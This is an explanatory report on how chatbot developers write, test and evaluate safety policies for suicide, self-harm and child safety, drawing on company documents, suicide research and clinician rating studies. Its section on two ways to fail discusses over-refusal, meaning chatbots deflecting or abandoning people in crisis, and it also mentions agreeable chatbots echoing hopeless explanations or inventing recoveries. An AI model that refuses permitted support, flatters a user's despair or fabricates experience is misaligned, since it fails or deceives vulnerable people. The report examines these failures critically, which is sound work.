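# Chatbot safety policies on suicide, self-harm and child safety: how they are written, tested and checked in use

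## What these policies are and what they must prevent

A content safety policy is a chatbot developer's written set of rules on what the chatbot should say, refuse or do when a conversation turns to a particular kind of harm. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on language models, programs that learn to carry on a conversation from large amounts of text. They were built for general use, such as help with homework, code, letters and recipes, but their users include people in crisis and children. Developers therefore have to decide in advance how a chatbot should answer someone who is thinking about suicide, how it should treat a fifteen-year-old user, and what should happen when someone asks it for sexual content about a child.

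*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the non-profit Partnership on AI, divides the work into three layers: the model, which training shapes; the product, which is what the user sees, such as a banner with a helpline number; and the policy, which consists of the rules and the procedures that people and automated systems use to apply them. The division is useful, but in practice the rules affect all three layers, and OpenAI and Anthropic each spread them over several documents written for different readers.

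### The kinds of document

Usage rules apply to the customer. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "suicide, self-harm, or disordered eating promotion or facilitation", and people who break the rules may lose access. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* more specifically forbids soliciting methods of self-harm or instructions for hiding it from others, with penalties ranging from a warning to the loss of the account. Read literally, that wording covers a person in crisis who asks about methods, even though Anthropic trains Claude to support such a person. Usage rules can only permit or forbid what customers do, so they don't specify how the chatbot should reply.

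To do that, a developer needs a specification of model behaviour. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI, including users and businesses that build applications on the model, can override a "root" instruction. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI put the ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm at root level and extended it to indirect hints and to ambiguous remarks that come with signs of distress. Most of the guidance on supportive conversations has a lower level of authority, which users and these businesses can explicitly override. OpenAI writes in that guidance that the assistant should "never change or quit the conversation". It also gives sample replies to a person who mentions suicide. It labels as a "violation" one reply that pleads discomfort and changes the subject, and another that says the assistant is not a therapist and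 gives a hotline number.

The Model Spec is evidence of what OpenAI intends, which may differ from what ChatGPT does. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation" and says the spec usually aims up to three months ahead of the models' present behaviour.

The working documents below the specification include taxonomies, which are detailed guides that sort sensitive conversations into types and describe good and bad responses to each. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company uses its taxonomies to teach the model and to track how well it performs before and after release. The teaching happens in post-training, the stage that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from text in general.

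Policies also include instructions for the systems that monitor conversations. A classifier is a model that reads messages or conversations and flags those of a defined kind. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the company's classifiers as Claude models, some specially trained and others working from a written prompt. For both types, someone has to write down what the classifier should flag. Human reviewers, whom OpenAI uses alongside its automated systems, need the same definition in a form they can apply consistently.

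Some developers also publish a crisis protocol, which briefly explains to the public and regulators what happens when the system detects suicidal talk. Anthropic has one. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), for the chatbot Pi, cites a California statute on companion chatbots as its legal basis.

### Three problems and three kinds of rule

The first concern is the user who is at risk. Suicidal ideation means thinking about ending one's life, and it ranges from a passing wish to be dead to a plan with intent. Non-suicidal self-injury means deliberately hurting oneself without intending to die. Saltz and Leibowicz treat them as distinct behaviours that often occur together, and stress that a person can move toward crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation. A rule triggered by a forbidden word is poorly suited to this. The person needs support, so the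 rule has to describe how to respond. The chatbot should acknowledge the feeling, avoid judgement and empty reassurance, withhold anything dangerous, point to people who can help, and stay in the conversation.

Some limits apply because the user is a child, even when nothing is wrong. They restrict, in age-appropriate ways, subjects that an adult may discuss freely. OpenAI added principles for users under 18 to its Model Spec in December 2025. It asks the model to take extra care with self-harm, romantic or sexualised role-play, graphic content, dangerous activities, body image and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. It also wants the model to avoid both condescending to teenagers and treating them as adults. Dataconomy (2025) reported the change alongside lawsuits over harm to minors, including one about the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine, in which OpenAI denies the allegations.

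Age-based limits work only if the service knows or can estimate the user's age. Some users state their age. For the others, a developer can try age prediction, which uses account and usage signals to estimate whether someone is under 18. Anthropic instead requires Claude.ai users to be adults, but it must still identify users who are under 18.

Policies need a flat prohibition to deal with people who seek to exploit children, because no context makes their requests legitimate. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video of the sexual abuse of children, including material made with AI where the law covers it. OpenAI bans CSAM "whether or not any portion is AI generated", and also bans grooming, which means winning a child's trust in order to abuse them. Anthropic bans sexualising minors even in fiction and role-play, defines a minor as anyone under 18 whatever the local law, and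 commits to reporting what it detects to the authorities. OpenAI generally lets its models translate or summarise other disallowed text that a user has supplied, because the user already has it. Sexual content involving minors was the only exception in the February 2025 version of the Model Spec, according to a summary by the blogger thezvi, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

These problems can occur together in real conversations, for example when a suicidal user is fourteen. A child who describes abuse to get help will use some of the same words as an abuser, so a developer who enforced the prohibition by topic alone would also block that child. The rule has to depend on what the person is trying to do, which the chatbot can judge only from text.

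### Two ways to fail

A chatbot can give harmful help, such as supplying a method of suicide or self-harm, agreeing that a person's life is hopeless, or coaching someone to hide injuries. It can also turn away a person who needs to talk, which is a form of over-refusal, meaning declining or deflecting a request that the policy permits. Efforts to prevent one error tend to produce the other. Anthropic's *Our approach to understanding and addressing AI harms* (2025) observes that models trained to be more helpful may lean towards harmful answers, while models trained too hard on harmlessness can withhold information even when the request is innocent. It reports a 45 per cent cut in unnecessary refusals in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, achieved by encouraging safe, helpful answers to ambiguous prompts. That figure covers requests of all kinds, so it doesn't show how the change affected people in distress.

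Refusal is not reliably the safer mistake in conversations about suicide, though it very nearly is for sexual content about children. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that cuts off a conversation may abandon a user in crisis, and that this may itself be a harm. They note that clinicians would not regard a bare referral to a hotline as a safety plan. Their comparison of public policies as of February 2026 shows that developers take different approaches. Google's policy was for Gemini to redirect prompts with a high probability of self-harm to crisis resources without continuing the conversation, while OpenAI's was for ChatGPT to offer empathy and "grounding" exercises, which steady a person by drawing attention to their surroundings. The comparison covers only stated policies and does not show which approach serves users better.

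The choice is hard when a message's intent is unclear. Anthropic sorts its test messages about suicide and self-harm into those with clear risk, benign ones such as questions about prevention research, and an ambiguous group that includes fiction, research and indirect expressions of distress. A novelist and a person planning to die might type the same sentence. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one way to make the choice easier, called "safe completion", in which the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest with care. The model must still identify which part is unsafe, and something the user wrote an hour earlier can make an ordinary question dangerous. OpenAI revised its policies in May 2026 to account for risk that builds up over time, while trying to avoid "overreacting in ordinary conversations".

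The same trade-off applies to classifiers, where it is measured by recall and precision. Recall is the share of relevant conversations that a classifier flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that are relevant. OpenAI compares the difficulty to testing for a rare disease. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease, and a test is right 99 per cent of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, 100 are sick and the test finds 99 of them, so recall is 99 per cent. But the test also flags 1 per cent of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999 false alarms. Precision is therefore 99 out of 10,098, or about 1 per cent.

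Conversations that signal suicidal thinking are also rare, so a developer who wants to miss few of them must accept many false alarms. This limits how drastically the developer can sensibly respond to a flagged conversation. A helpline banner does very little harm to someone flagged by mistake, while ending the conversation or calling someone does much more. Anthropic therefore shows its banner quite freely, including to people working on fiction about suicide. Better classifiers would help only to a limited extent, since Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* points out that any assessment of risk has low power to predict who will come to harm.

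### From a definition of harm to a working rule

OpenAI has published a five-step process for this kind of work, and its October 2025 update on suicide and self-harm shows what the steps involve in practice.

1. Define the problem. Staff map the types of potential harm. For suicide they separate explicit signs of planning or intent from fainter indications of ideation.
2. Begin to measure it, with tests, data from real conversations and research on users. Because the relevant conversations are rare, OpenAI also builds sets of deliberately difficult ones, so the error rates on these say little about typical use.
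3. Validate the approach. Outside mental health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
4. Mitigate the risks. OpenAI post-trains the model and changes the product around it, for instance by widening access to hotlines and moving sensitive conversations to safer models.
5. Continue measuring, and repeat where the results fall short.

Because measurement comes before outside review in this order, the first figures may rest on definitions that no outsider has yet examined. OpenAI warns that later figures may not be comparable with earlier ones as its taxonomies and methods change.

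Anthropic says its process starts earlier, with harm in general. Under its Unified Harm Framework, staff are meant to consider physical, psychological, economic and societal effects, and effects on individual autonomy. For each, Anthropic weighs factors such as likelihood, scale, duration, who is affected, how much the technology contributes and whether anyone can feasibly reduce the harm. The company describes the framework as a lens, with no formal grading, so two careful people could presumably use it and write different rules.

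The next step is Policy Vulnerability Testing. Outside specialists, including some in child safety and mental health, name their concerns, and Anthropic checks the policy against them by giving the model difficult prompts. It uses the findings to adjust the policy, the training and the detection systems. Anthropic's published example comes from another field, elections. Before the 2024 US election, it worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue to test when Claude might give outdated information, and then added a banner that sent voters to an authoritative source.

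Training comes next, followed by evaluation before release. Anthropic uses single-turn tests, which examine one reply to one message, and multi-turn tests, which run over a conversation of many messages, often with a simulated user (a language model instructed to play a person). Its own models act as model judges, grading the responses against a written rubric, with human review as a further check. Once Claude is in use, classifiers can steer a reply by adding instructions or, in a narrow set of cases, stop it. Staff also monitor patterns across conversations.

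### What outsiders can see

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their usage rules and a good deal about their methods. OpenAI also publishes summary scores and the Model Spec, which includes worked examples. Anthropic also publishes its crisis protocol and reports test results in the "system cards" that accompany new model families. Most of the more detailed rules are not public. OpenAI states that the Model Spec leaves out some internal policy distinctions, and its October 2025 announcement described the taxonomies but did not publish them. Anthropic mentions internal procedures for cases that reach it through user reports or third parties, but gives only their general basis.

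OpenAI notes that a detailed policy against revealing hazardous information can itself contain that information. A full list of what a chatbot must never tell a suicidal person would be an obvious example. This is a good reason to withhold some details, but it doesn't apply to, for example, a description of a good reply to a frightened teenager, which endangers nobody.

OpenAI scored its updated GPT-5 model at 91 per cent compliance with the company's own taxonomy on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, against 77 per cent for the previous version. A reader can accept that the model moved closer to what OpenAI wanted but still cannot judge whether OpenAI wanted the right thing. Other developers disclose less. Saltz and Leibowicz found some public policy on self-harm at every company they compared except the Chinese developer DeepSeek, but much patchier documentation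 of how the companies detect a crisis or evaluate their response. They wrote the primer for a workshop held in OpenAI's New York offices with staff from several AI companies present, where participants broadly agreed that it is insufficient for laboratories to measure their own systems against their own rubrics.

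## What suicide research tells a policy writer

A developer looking for an outside standard can start with research on suicide, most of which is older than chatbots. Researchers studied newspaper coverage, school pupils, hospital patients and people who received telephone counselling, so each finding needs a further argument to support a rule for a chatbot. Some of those arguments are short and fairly safe, but others are closer to guesswork.

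### News coverage, imitation and stories of coping

The worry that talk of suicide spreads suicide comes largely from research on news coverage. *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide* (2020), by Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues, pooled studies that compared the number of suicides before and after media reports. Across 14 studies, suicides rose by 13 per cent after coverage of a celebrity's suicide (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 18), over a median follow-up of 28 days. Where the reports gave the method, deaths by that method rose by 30 per cent (11 studies, interval 18 to 44). For coverage of suicide in general, each additional article was associated with a rise of only 0.2 per cent, and the interval included zero.

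These figures are for whole populations, and nobody knows whether the people who died had seen the reports. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues say that their data cannot establish cause, and they found signs that studies with null results had gone unpublished. Three of the 14 celebrity studies concerned the same person, and leaving out two of them reduced the 13 per cent figure to 10 per cent. The null result for general coverage is weaker still, because it comes from five studies with a median follow-up of one day and search terms broad enough to include both alarming and hopeful reports.

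This research most clearly suggests that a chatbot should withhold information about methods, and it seems reasonable to apply the media findings to chatbots here. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues think that reports make a method come to mind more readily for someone already considering suicide. A chatbot's answer could have the same effect, and it would go to someone who had asked for it. The celebrity effect probably depends on people identifying with a public figure, so it matters mainly when a user asks about a famous person's death. The results for general coverage give developers no reason to ban the whole subject.

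The meta-analysis excluded fiction, and according to a later review led by Niederkrotenthaler (2021), researchers have studied suicide in entertainment media considerably less than suicide in the news. A rule about role-play or short stories therefore rests mostly on analogy.

Media stories may also protect people. Researchers call this the Papageno effect, after a character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* who prepares to end his life and is persuaded not to. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which stories of coping and recovery reduced suicidal thinking and suicides, and may have led more people to seek help. One example is a song by the rapper Logic, titled with the number of the US helpline, which substantially increased calls to it. The paper does not pool these effects into a single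 figure. *Media Roles in Suicide Prevention* (Sisask and Värnik, 2012), a review of 56 articles, found less research on protection than on harm.

For a chatbot, this suggests talking about how people get through a crisis, as well as avoiding dangerous detail. But the research applies less directly to chatbots than it seems to, because its stories were mostly about people who had survived a crisis, and a chatbot has no such experience. It can describe how others have coped, but if it invents a recovery of its own, it deceives someone in distress.

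### From findings to rules about language

Journalists have had guidance of this kind for over two decades. The World Health Organization and the International Association for Suicide Prevention issued the current international version in 2023, with 14 recommendations that Scotti Requena and colleagues list in full. Six tell reporters what to do, such as saying accurately where to find help and reporting stories of coping. The other eight tell them what not to do, including describing the method or location, reducing a suicide to a single cause, revealing the details of a suicide note, and presenting suicide as a viable solution to problems.

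Much of this applies to chatbots with little rewording, though the advice on headlines and story placement has no obvious equivalent. The recommendation against attributing suicide to a single cause is easy to overlook. A user may write that losing a job has left only one way out, and a chatbot trained to be agreeable could repeat that simple explanation, much as a careless reporter might print it.

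Scotti Requena and colleagues pooled 15 before-and-after studies of guidelines on reporting suicide, from 11 countries. After guidelines came out, news items were 33 per cent more likely to leave out the method and 56 per cent more likely to educate the public accurately. The effect on deaths is unknown, because only three studies measured it and their combined estimate was a 3 per cent fall, with an interval from a 16 per cent fall to an 11 per cent rise. A developer who adopts these rules therefore has good reason to expect safer language but little basis for promising fewer suicides.

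The #chatsafe guidelines, from the Australian youth mental health organisation Orygen, are closer to a chatbot's situation. Orygen wrote them for young people who discuss suicide online, and they cover how to answer someone who may be at risk as well as how to post about suicide. They advise against method details and against wording such as "committed suicide", which recalls a crime, or a "successful" attempt. Orygen asked panels of professionals and young people to rate proposed statements, and kept those most of them agreed on. The ratings are evidence of informed agreement, which is useful for choosing words, but they do not measure how those words affect readers.

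### Asking about suicide

A policy writer also has to decide whether the chatbot should ask a user directly about suicidal thoughts. *Belief in suicide prevention myths and its effect on helping*, a national survey of Australian adults, found that almost a third believed the question would plant the idea, and that those who did were less likely to have asked someone at risk. The people who write and grade a chatbot's training examples may well share this belief unless someone corrects it.

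Research gives little support to the fear that asking people about suicide makes them consider it. *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 13 papers on adolescents and adults, some from the general population and some at known risk. None reported that asking led to a statistically significant rise in suicidal ideation. In the largest trial described in the review, 1,172 high-school students answered questions about suicide and 1,170 did not. Two days later, those who had answered the questions reported less distress than the others.

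It is less certain whether asking about suicide helps. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide* (Blades, Stritzke and colleagues, 2018) combined 18 studies and found that suicidal ideation fell by 0.13 standard deviations after people were asked. That is a small fall, though it was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. But the analysis compared people before and after they were asked, and people who start out in distress often improve anyway. *What's the harm in asking?*, a review from the CHEO Research Institute, pooled only studies with a comparison group that had not been asked. Across eight studies, it found no significant effect, helpful or harmful, on suicidal behaviour, self-injury or distress. It concludes that more trials with a low risk of bias are needed to settle the question.

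Averages can also hide people who react badly. Dazzi and colleagues describe a study of 63 women with borderline personality disorder and a history of suicide attempts, whom researchers assessed every four months for two years. Suicidality rose during 16.4 per cent of the sessions and fell during 17.5 per cent, so the average barely changed even though individual women's suicidality did. A published reply to the review, *Suicidal ideation and research ethics committees*, objects that nobody can rule out harm to one particular participant. That is true, but nobody can rule out harm from staying silent either, and a chatbot that avoids asking about suicide will also miss people who would have answered.

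On balance, the evidence favours a rule that the chatbot should ask plainly when a user gives signs of risk, but the wording of the question matters. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* analysed recorded consultations and found that psychiatrists tended to use negative questions, such as "you're not feeling suicidal, are you?", which bias patients towards answering no. A quarter of the patients gave an ambivalent account instead of a yes or no, and the psychiatrists tended to press them for one or the other. A chatbot could do better fairly easily by asking an open question and accepting an uncertain answer.

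These findings are weaker evidence for chatbots because in these studies a researcher or clinician asked about suicide, usually with some plan for what to do if the answer was yes. A chatbot may ask when no person is available to follow up. The findings suggest that asking is safe enough, but only if the chatbot can then offer something useful. They also come mostly from occasional questioning. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* found no overall harm from repeated daily surveys, but a few patients reacted negatively. That is some reason not to ask in every conversation regardless of what the user has written.

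### Distance from means, safety plans and people to call

Limiting access to the means of suicide has some of the strongest evidence in suicide prevention. Suicidal crises are often brief, and many people who cannot use the method they had in mind do not look for another. *Interventions to reduce suicides at suicide hotspots* (Pirkis, Too and colleagues, 2015) pooled before-and-after studies of places where suicides were frequent, and found that restricting access cut deaths there by about 90 per cent. Some people may have died elsewhere instead, so the national effect is probably smaller.

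A chatbot can't control physical access to a suicide method. Refusing to describe one closes only one source of information among many, so a developer can't apply the 90 per cent figure to refusals. The value of delay still applies, though. It is a reason to withhold the information even when a search engine might supply it, and to encourage the person to put distance between themselves and anything they might use, preferably with help from someone they trust. The chatbot can do this without listing what those things might be.

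A safety plan is also meant to help a person get through a dangerous period. With a clinician, the person lists their warning signs, things they can do alone, people and places that offer distraction, people and professionals they can ask for help, and ways to make their surroundings safer. Stanley, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Comparison of the Safety Planning Intervention With Follow-up vs Usual Care*, studied 1,640 suicidal patients at nine emergency departments for US veterans. Over six months, 3.0 per cent of those who received a plan and follow-up calls showed suicidal behaviour, compared with 5.3 per cent of those who received usual care. The study did not allocate hospitals at random, so differences between them could explain part of the gap. NHS England has since adopted the aim of a safety plan for every patient with suicidal thoughts, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists'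 *New NHSE suicide guidance will "greatly benefit vulnerable people" says RCPsych* (2025).

A chatbot could help someone draft a list like this, and a rule to that effect seems sensible. But the package Stanley and colleagues tested also included phone calls from staff after the patient went home, and their study cannot separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls. A list that a user types into a chat window and never sees again offers much less than that package.

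The evidence on telephone support is encouraging but not very strong. Dazzi and colleagues summarise a study of 101 adolescents who received telephone counselling for suicidal intent. The adolescents' urgency, hopelessness and agitation fell between the start and end of the session, but it is hard to know how long this lasted or, without a comparison group, how much of it was due to the counsellor. In a trial with 605 participants, people whom staff reached by telephone a month after a suicide attempt were less likely to attempt suicide again than people who received no call. However, staff made those calls as planned follow-up, whereas people usually have to ring a crisis line themselves.

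All of this evidence concerns talking to a human, so it supports directing users to a helpline but doesn't show that a chatbot would have the same effect. It also doesn't show that people who see a helpline number will call it. The increase in calls after Logic's song suggests that a prompt can work, but a banner in a chat window is a rather different prompt from a song.

### Why a low-risk rating should not close the door

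To save its fullest response for people in real danger, a system would have to identify them, which clinicians have tried to do for decades with little success. *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2017) pooled 365 studies from 50 years of research that followed people over time, and found prediction "only slightly better than chance" for every outcome. In a plain-language account, Franklin and Ribeiro explain that a random guess is right about 50 per cent of the time, and that no known risk factor does much better than 60 per cent. Part of the reason is that most studies tested one factor at a time, over almost ten years on average, which tells us little about a person's risk in the coming days.

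Franklin and Ribeiro hoped that machine learning would do better by combining hundreds of factors, and they pointed to early results of around 90 per cent accuracy. But Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, reviewed 53 studies covering 35 million records and judged the algorithms no better than the old questionnaires. Depending on the outcome and the study design, the algorithms identified between 45 and 82 per cent of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, and rated the rest low risk.

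Most people flagged by a suicide-prediction algorithm will not die by suicide, largely because suicide is rare, as with OpenAI's rare-disease test. Suppose a flag multiplies a person's estimated odds of suicide by ten, which is about the best that Spittal and colleagues found on average. In the general population, only about one in 1,000 of the people flagged will die by suicide within a year. Among people discharged from hospital after self-harm, of whom about 2 per cent die by suicide within a year, the figure for those flagged would be about 17 per cent. A general-purpose chatbot's users are much more like the general population than like these patients.

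NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) describes a "low-risk paradox": most people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide had been assessed as at low or no risk. It treats this as proof that the ratings don't work, which goes a little too far. Suppose staff rate 9,000 patients low risk and 1,000 high risk, and 0.2 per cent of the first group and 1 per cent of the second die by suicide. The death rate is five times higher in the high-risk group, but 18 of the 28 deaths are in the low-risk group. This is still a good reason not to withhold support from people rated low risk, because a service that did so would turn away most of the people who were going to die.

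In 2022 the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues clinical guidance in England, told staff not to use risk tools to decide who gets treatment after self-harm or who goes home, according to the University of Manchester's *Clinical guidelines on risk assessment*. Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2026), in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, object that NICE's evidence review included only two studies, and that the committee relied mainly on its own experience when it claimed that tools do harm. They add that nobody has tested whether clinicians deny care more often when they use tools than when they rely on ordinary judgement. Fazel helped to develop some of these tools, but the criticism of the evidence seems fair. He and Seyedsalehi still want any tool to be tested on new patients, and its effects measured, before anyone uses it. The argument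 for risk tools is that they help stretched services to ration care, but a chatbot can give every user a kind and careful reply, so a developer has little to gain from rationing.

A chatbot may still be able to recognise suicidal talk, because reading a message for a wish to die is much easier than forecasting whether the writer will act. A policy should therefore have the chatbot respond to what the person has expressed and what they need, and keep support available even when the signs look mild. It also should not rule out risk because the person denies suicidal thoughts. AusDoc's *Landmark study shakes long-held view on risks of suicide ideation* reports Australian research in which nearly all patients who told a doctor of suicidal thoughts did not go on to die by suicide, while most patients who did die by suicide had denied having such thoughts.

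### Research on chatbots themselves

Suicidal people already talk to chatbots in large numbers. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that one in eight US adolescents and young adults uses chatbots for some kind of mental health support, and a report from OpenAI that 1.2 million people a week express suicidal intent or plans to ChatGPT. Little research has yet directly studied how these conversations affect people, and most of the recent work examines how the chatbots respond.

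In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (July 2025), Judd, Vaz and colleagues had 43 therapists and trainees play five fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an openly published language model. Each message disclosed one more risk factor from Franklin and colleagues' list, such as hopelessness or an earlier attempt, and the clinicians graded 829 replies. As the disclosures increased, the model became less likely to invite the person to keep talking, and it often failed to name the risk. Judd and colleagues warn that a user could feel dismissed or abandoned. However, the number of disclosures grew with the length of the conversation, so length alone may explain some of the drop in invitations to talk. The study also tested only one model, which is well behind today's leading systems.

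Belli and colleagues replace the human actors with simulated users, built from 100 invented personas, and a model judge grades whether the chatbot detects risk, asks about it and guides the person to human care. Simulated users can behave very differently from a person in crisis. In early versions, they wrote several tidy paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. One scoring choice also fits badly with the research on denial, because the test can treat guidance towards human care as not relevant if a simulated user shows signs of risk but then denies suicidal thoughts.

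Both studies can show that a chatbot departs from good clinical practice, but not whether the departure hurts anyone, as Judd and colleagues acknowledge about their own study. There is a little testimony from users. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, published by Maples and colleagues in 2024, 3 per cent said that it had halted their suicidal thoughts. The students had chosen to use the product and there was no comparison group, so a developer can't work out from this figure how many others it failed or made worse. Finding that out would mean following people for months after the conversation ends, as Stanley and colleagues did with their patients.

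## Consulting outside experts, and what to do when they disagree

Nobody has yet measured how conversations with chatbots affect suicidal people over time, so developers rely heavily on the judgement of clinicians and researchers. These experts are given several different jobs, and a developer who reports having "consulted experts" may mean any of these jobs.

### What developers ask experts to do

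Some experts review draft definitions, such as what counts as an indirect sign of suicidal intent. They can spot a missing category or a distinction that no clinician would make, but they can't tell from a document what will happen once software applies the rule.

*From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) describes how two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled a set of rules for a chatbot's replies. One rule was that a reply to someone in crisis must include a recognised crisis resource. The researchers' software treated every uncertain fact as a sign of danger. After they revised the rules and the software's instructions, it blocked 16 per cent of replies to borderline prompts that most safety models had judged harmless, up from 6 per cent. The researchers showed the two clinicians this drawback of the cautious default, which reading the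 policy alone would not have revealed. The clinicians kept the default.

Other experts write model answers for a chatbot to imitate. A model answer shows what a skilled person would write with time to think, but not which other answers would also be acceptable. Experts also rate a chatbot's replies, which lets a developer compare two versions of the chatbot, though the raters see only text and never learn what the user did next.

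Specialists stress-test a draft policy by trying to make it fail, as in Anthropic's Policy Vulnerability Testing. They can find serious gaps but can't tell how often ordinary users would run into them. Experts who advise on product features might say whether a warning to parents sounds accusing, but only families who receive it can show whether it leads to a useful conversation.

### The main arrangements

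OpenAI's largest pool of advisers is its Global Physician Network. In October 2025 OpenAI said the network included nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who had practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them had helped with its mental health research over the previous few months by writing ideal responses, analysing or rating replies, or giving general advice. By August 2026 the company said it was working with more than 260 mental health experts. These totals don't measure how much each person contributed, since a clinician who gave feedback once counts the same as one who rated hundreds of replies.

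A smaller group advises on broader questions. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) lists six members, whose fields include child development, human-computer interaction and digital mental health. OpenAI consulted individual members about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager may be in distress, and their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* criticised the choice of members. A separate group of clinicians from the physician network, some of whom work in crisis intervention, also helps shape the model's behaviour and policies, which partly answers the criticism.

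OpenAI's *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026) describes the company's newer partnership with the main US professional body for psychologists. The two organisations have held a meeting with clinicians, educators and young people. They plan guidance for parents, clinicians and school psychologists, and more meetings with teenagers and families. OpenAI hopes this will lead to stronger safeguards, but most of the specific things it has announced are advice for the adults around a child.

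Anthropic relies more on specialist organisations. ThroughLine, which maintains a checked list of helplines in more than 170 countries, supplies the contacts in Claude's crisis banner and has advised Anthropic on empathetic crisis response. By December 2025 Anthropic had also begun working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which helped write the international guidance for journalists. The association is bringing together clinicians, researchers and people who have lived with suicidal thoughts to advise on Claude's conversations, product design and tests. Anthropic's in-house experts also help decide how Claude should behave.

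Google and Meta also have outside advisers, but their best-known groups were formed for other products. Meta's Safety Advisory Council grew out of a board that Facebook set up in 2009 for its social network, and YouTube, which Google owns, has a Youth and Families Advisory Committee. Neither is closely comparable to a pool of clinicians who rate a chatbot's replies.

### What the clinicians' ratings show

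For its October 2025 update, OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 answers from its new GPT-5 model and earlier models. They found 52 per cent fewer undesired answers from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide (n = 630). There were 39 per cent fewer in conversations about psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, and 42 per cent fewer in those about emotional reliance on the chatbot.

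The clinicians evidently saw an improvement, but its size is hard to judge. A 52 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 40 bad answers in every 100 to about 19, or from 10 to about 5. In its announcement, OpenAI did not give the rate for either model or say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply.

The clinicians also disagreed with one another. OpenAI reports that they reached the same conclusion about whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Two people who marked replies at random would also agree on many of them. Cohen's kappa allows for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

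Suppose two clinicians agree on 75 per cent of answers, and each marks 30 per cent as undesirable. If their marks were unrelated, both would object to 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of answers and both would accept 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent. Chance alone would therefore produce 58 per cent agreement, and kappa is

(0.75 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.17 ÷ 0.42, or about 0.40.

Out of 200 answers, both of these clinicians would object to 35, and each would object to another 25 that the other accepted. So at least one of them would object to 85 answers, and they would agree about fewer than half of those.

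The 30 per cent is an assumption, and the result depends on it. Kappa would be 0.50 if each clinician objected to half the answers, and about 0.22 if each objected to a fifth. OpenAI published the raw agreement but not the share of answers that clinicians rejected, so outsiders can't calculate the actual kappa. The company calls the reliability "fair", which seems about right.

This much disagreement doesn't invalidate the 52 per cent fall. If the clinicians' errors were random and affected both models equally, they would tend to make the difference between the models look smaller, so the true improvement could be larger. A shared mistaken preference would be a bigger problem, for example if the clinicians favoured replies that mention more services, whether or not anyone calls them.

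### Why clinicians disagree

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to score 360 replies that four language models had written to invented prompts. After a 90-minute session on how to use the scales, each psychiatrist scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in scores that reflects real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Researchers commonly treat values below 0.40 as poor.

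Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists had understood the task but wanted different things. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and was fairly content if it couldn't. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. Expert C paid most attention to culture, and gave high marks for "boundaries" only if the chatbot reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and Expert C gave 92 per cent of all replies a 2 on boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A had given a 4.

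In its Model Spec, OpenAI partly takes a side on this question by rejecting responses that offer only a hotline number and a reminder that the assistant is not a therapist. Expert C would presumably also want more than that, but would want the reminder included.

Jafari and colleagues stress that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, but their figures support a milder claim. The psychiatrists disagreed slightly more about replies on hallucinations. Scores differed from the group's average by about 0.60 of a point for suicidal ideation and 0.46 for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which is a small gap on a five-point scale. The researchers acknowledge that three psychiatrists trained in the United States cannot represent the whole profession.

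Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, found much better agreement when they checked the VERA-MH test against human judgement. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians on each, using a 30-item form about specific behaviour, such as whether the chatbot had asked a clear question about suicidal thoughts. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that allows for chance, was 0.77, and all three clinicians agreed on about 75 per cent of the judgements. But when two clinicians differed, the most common split was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm".

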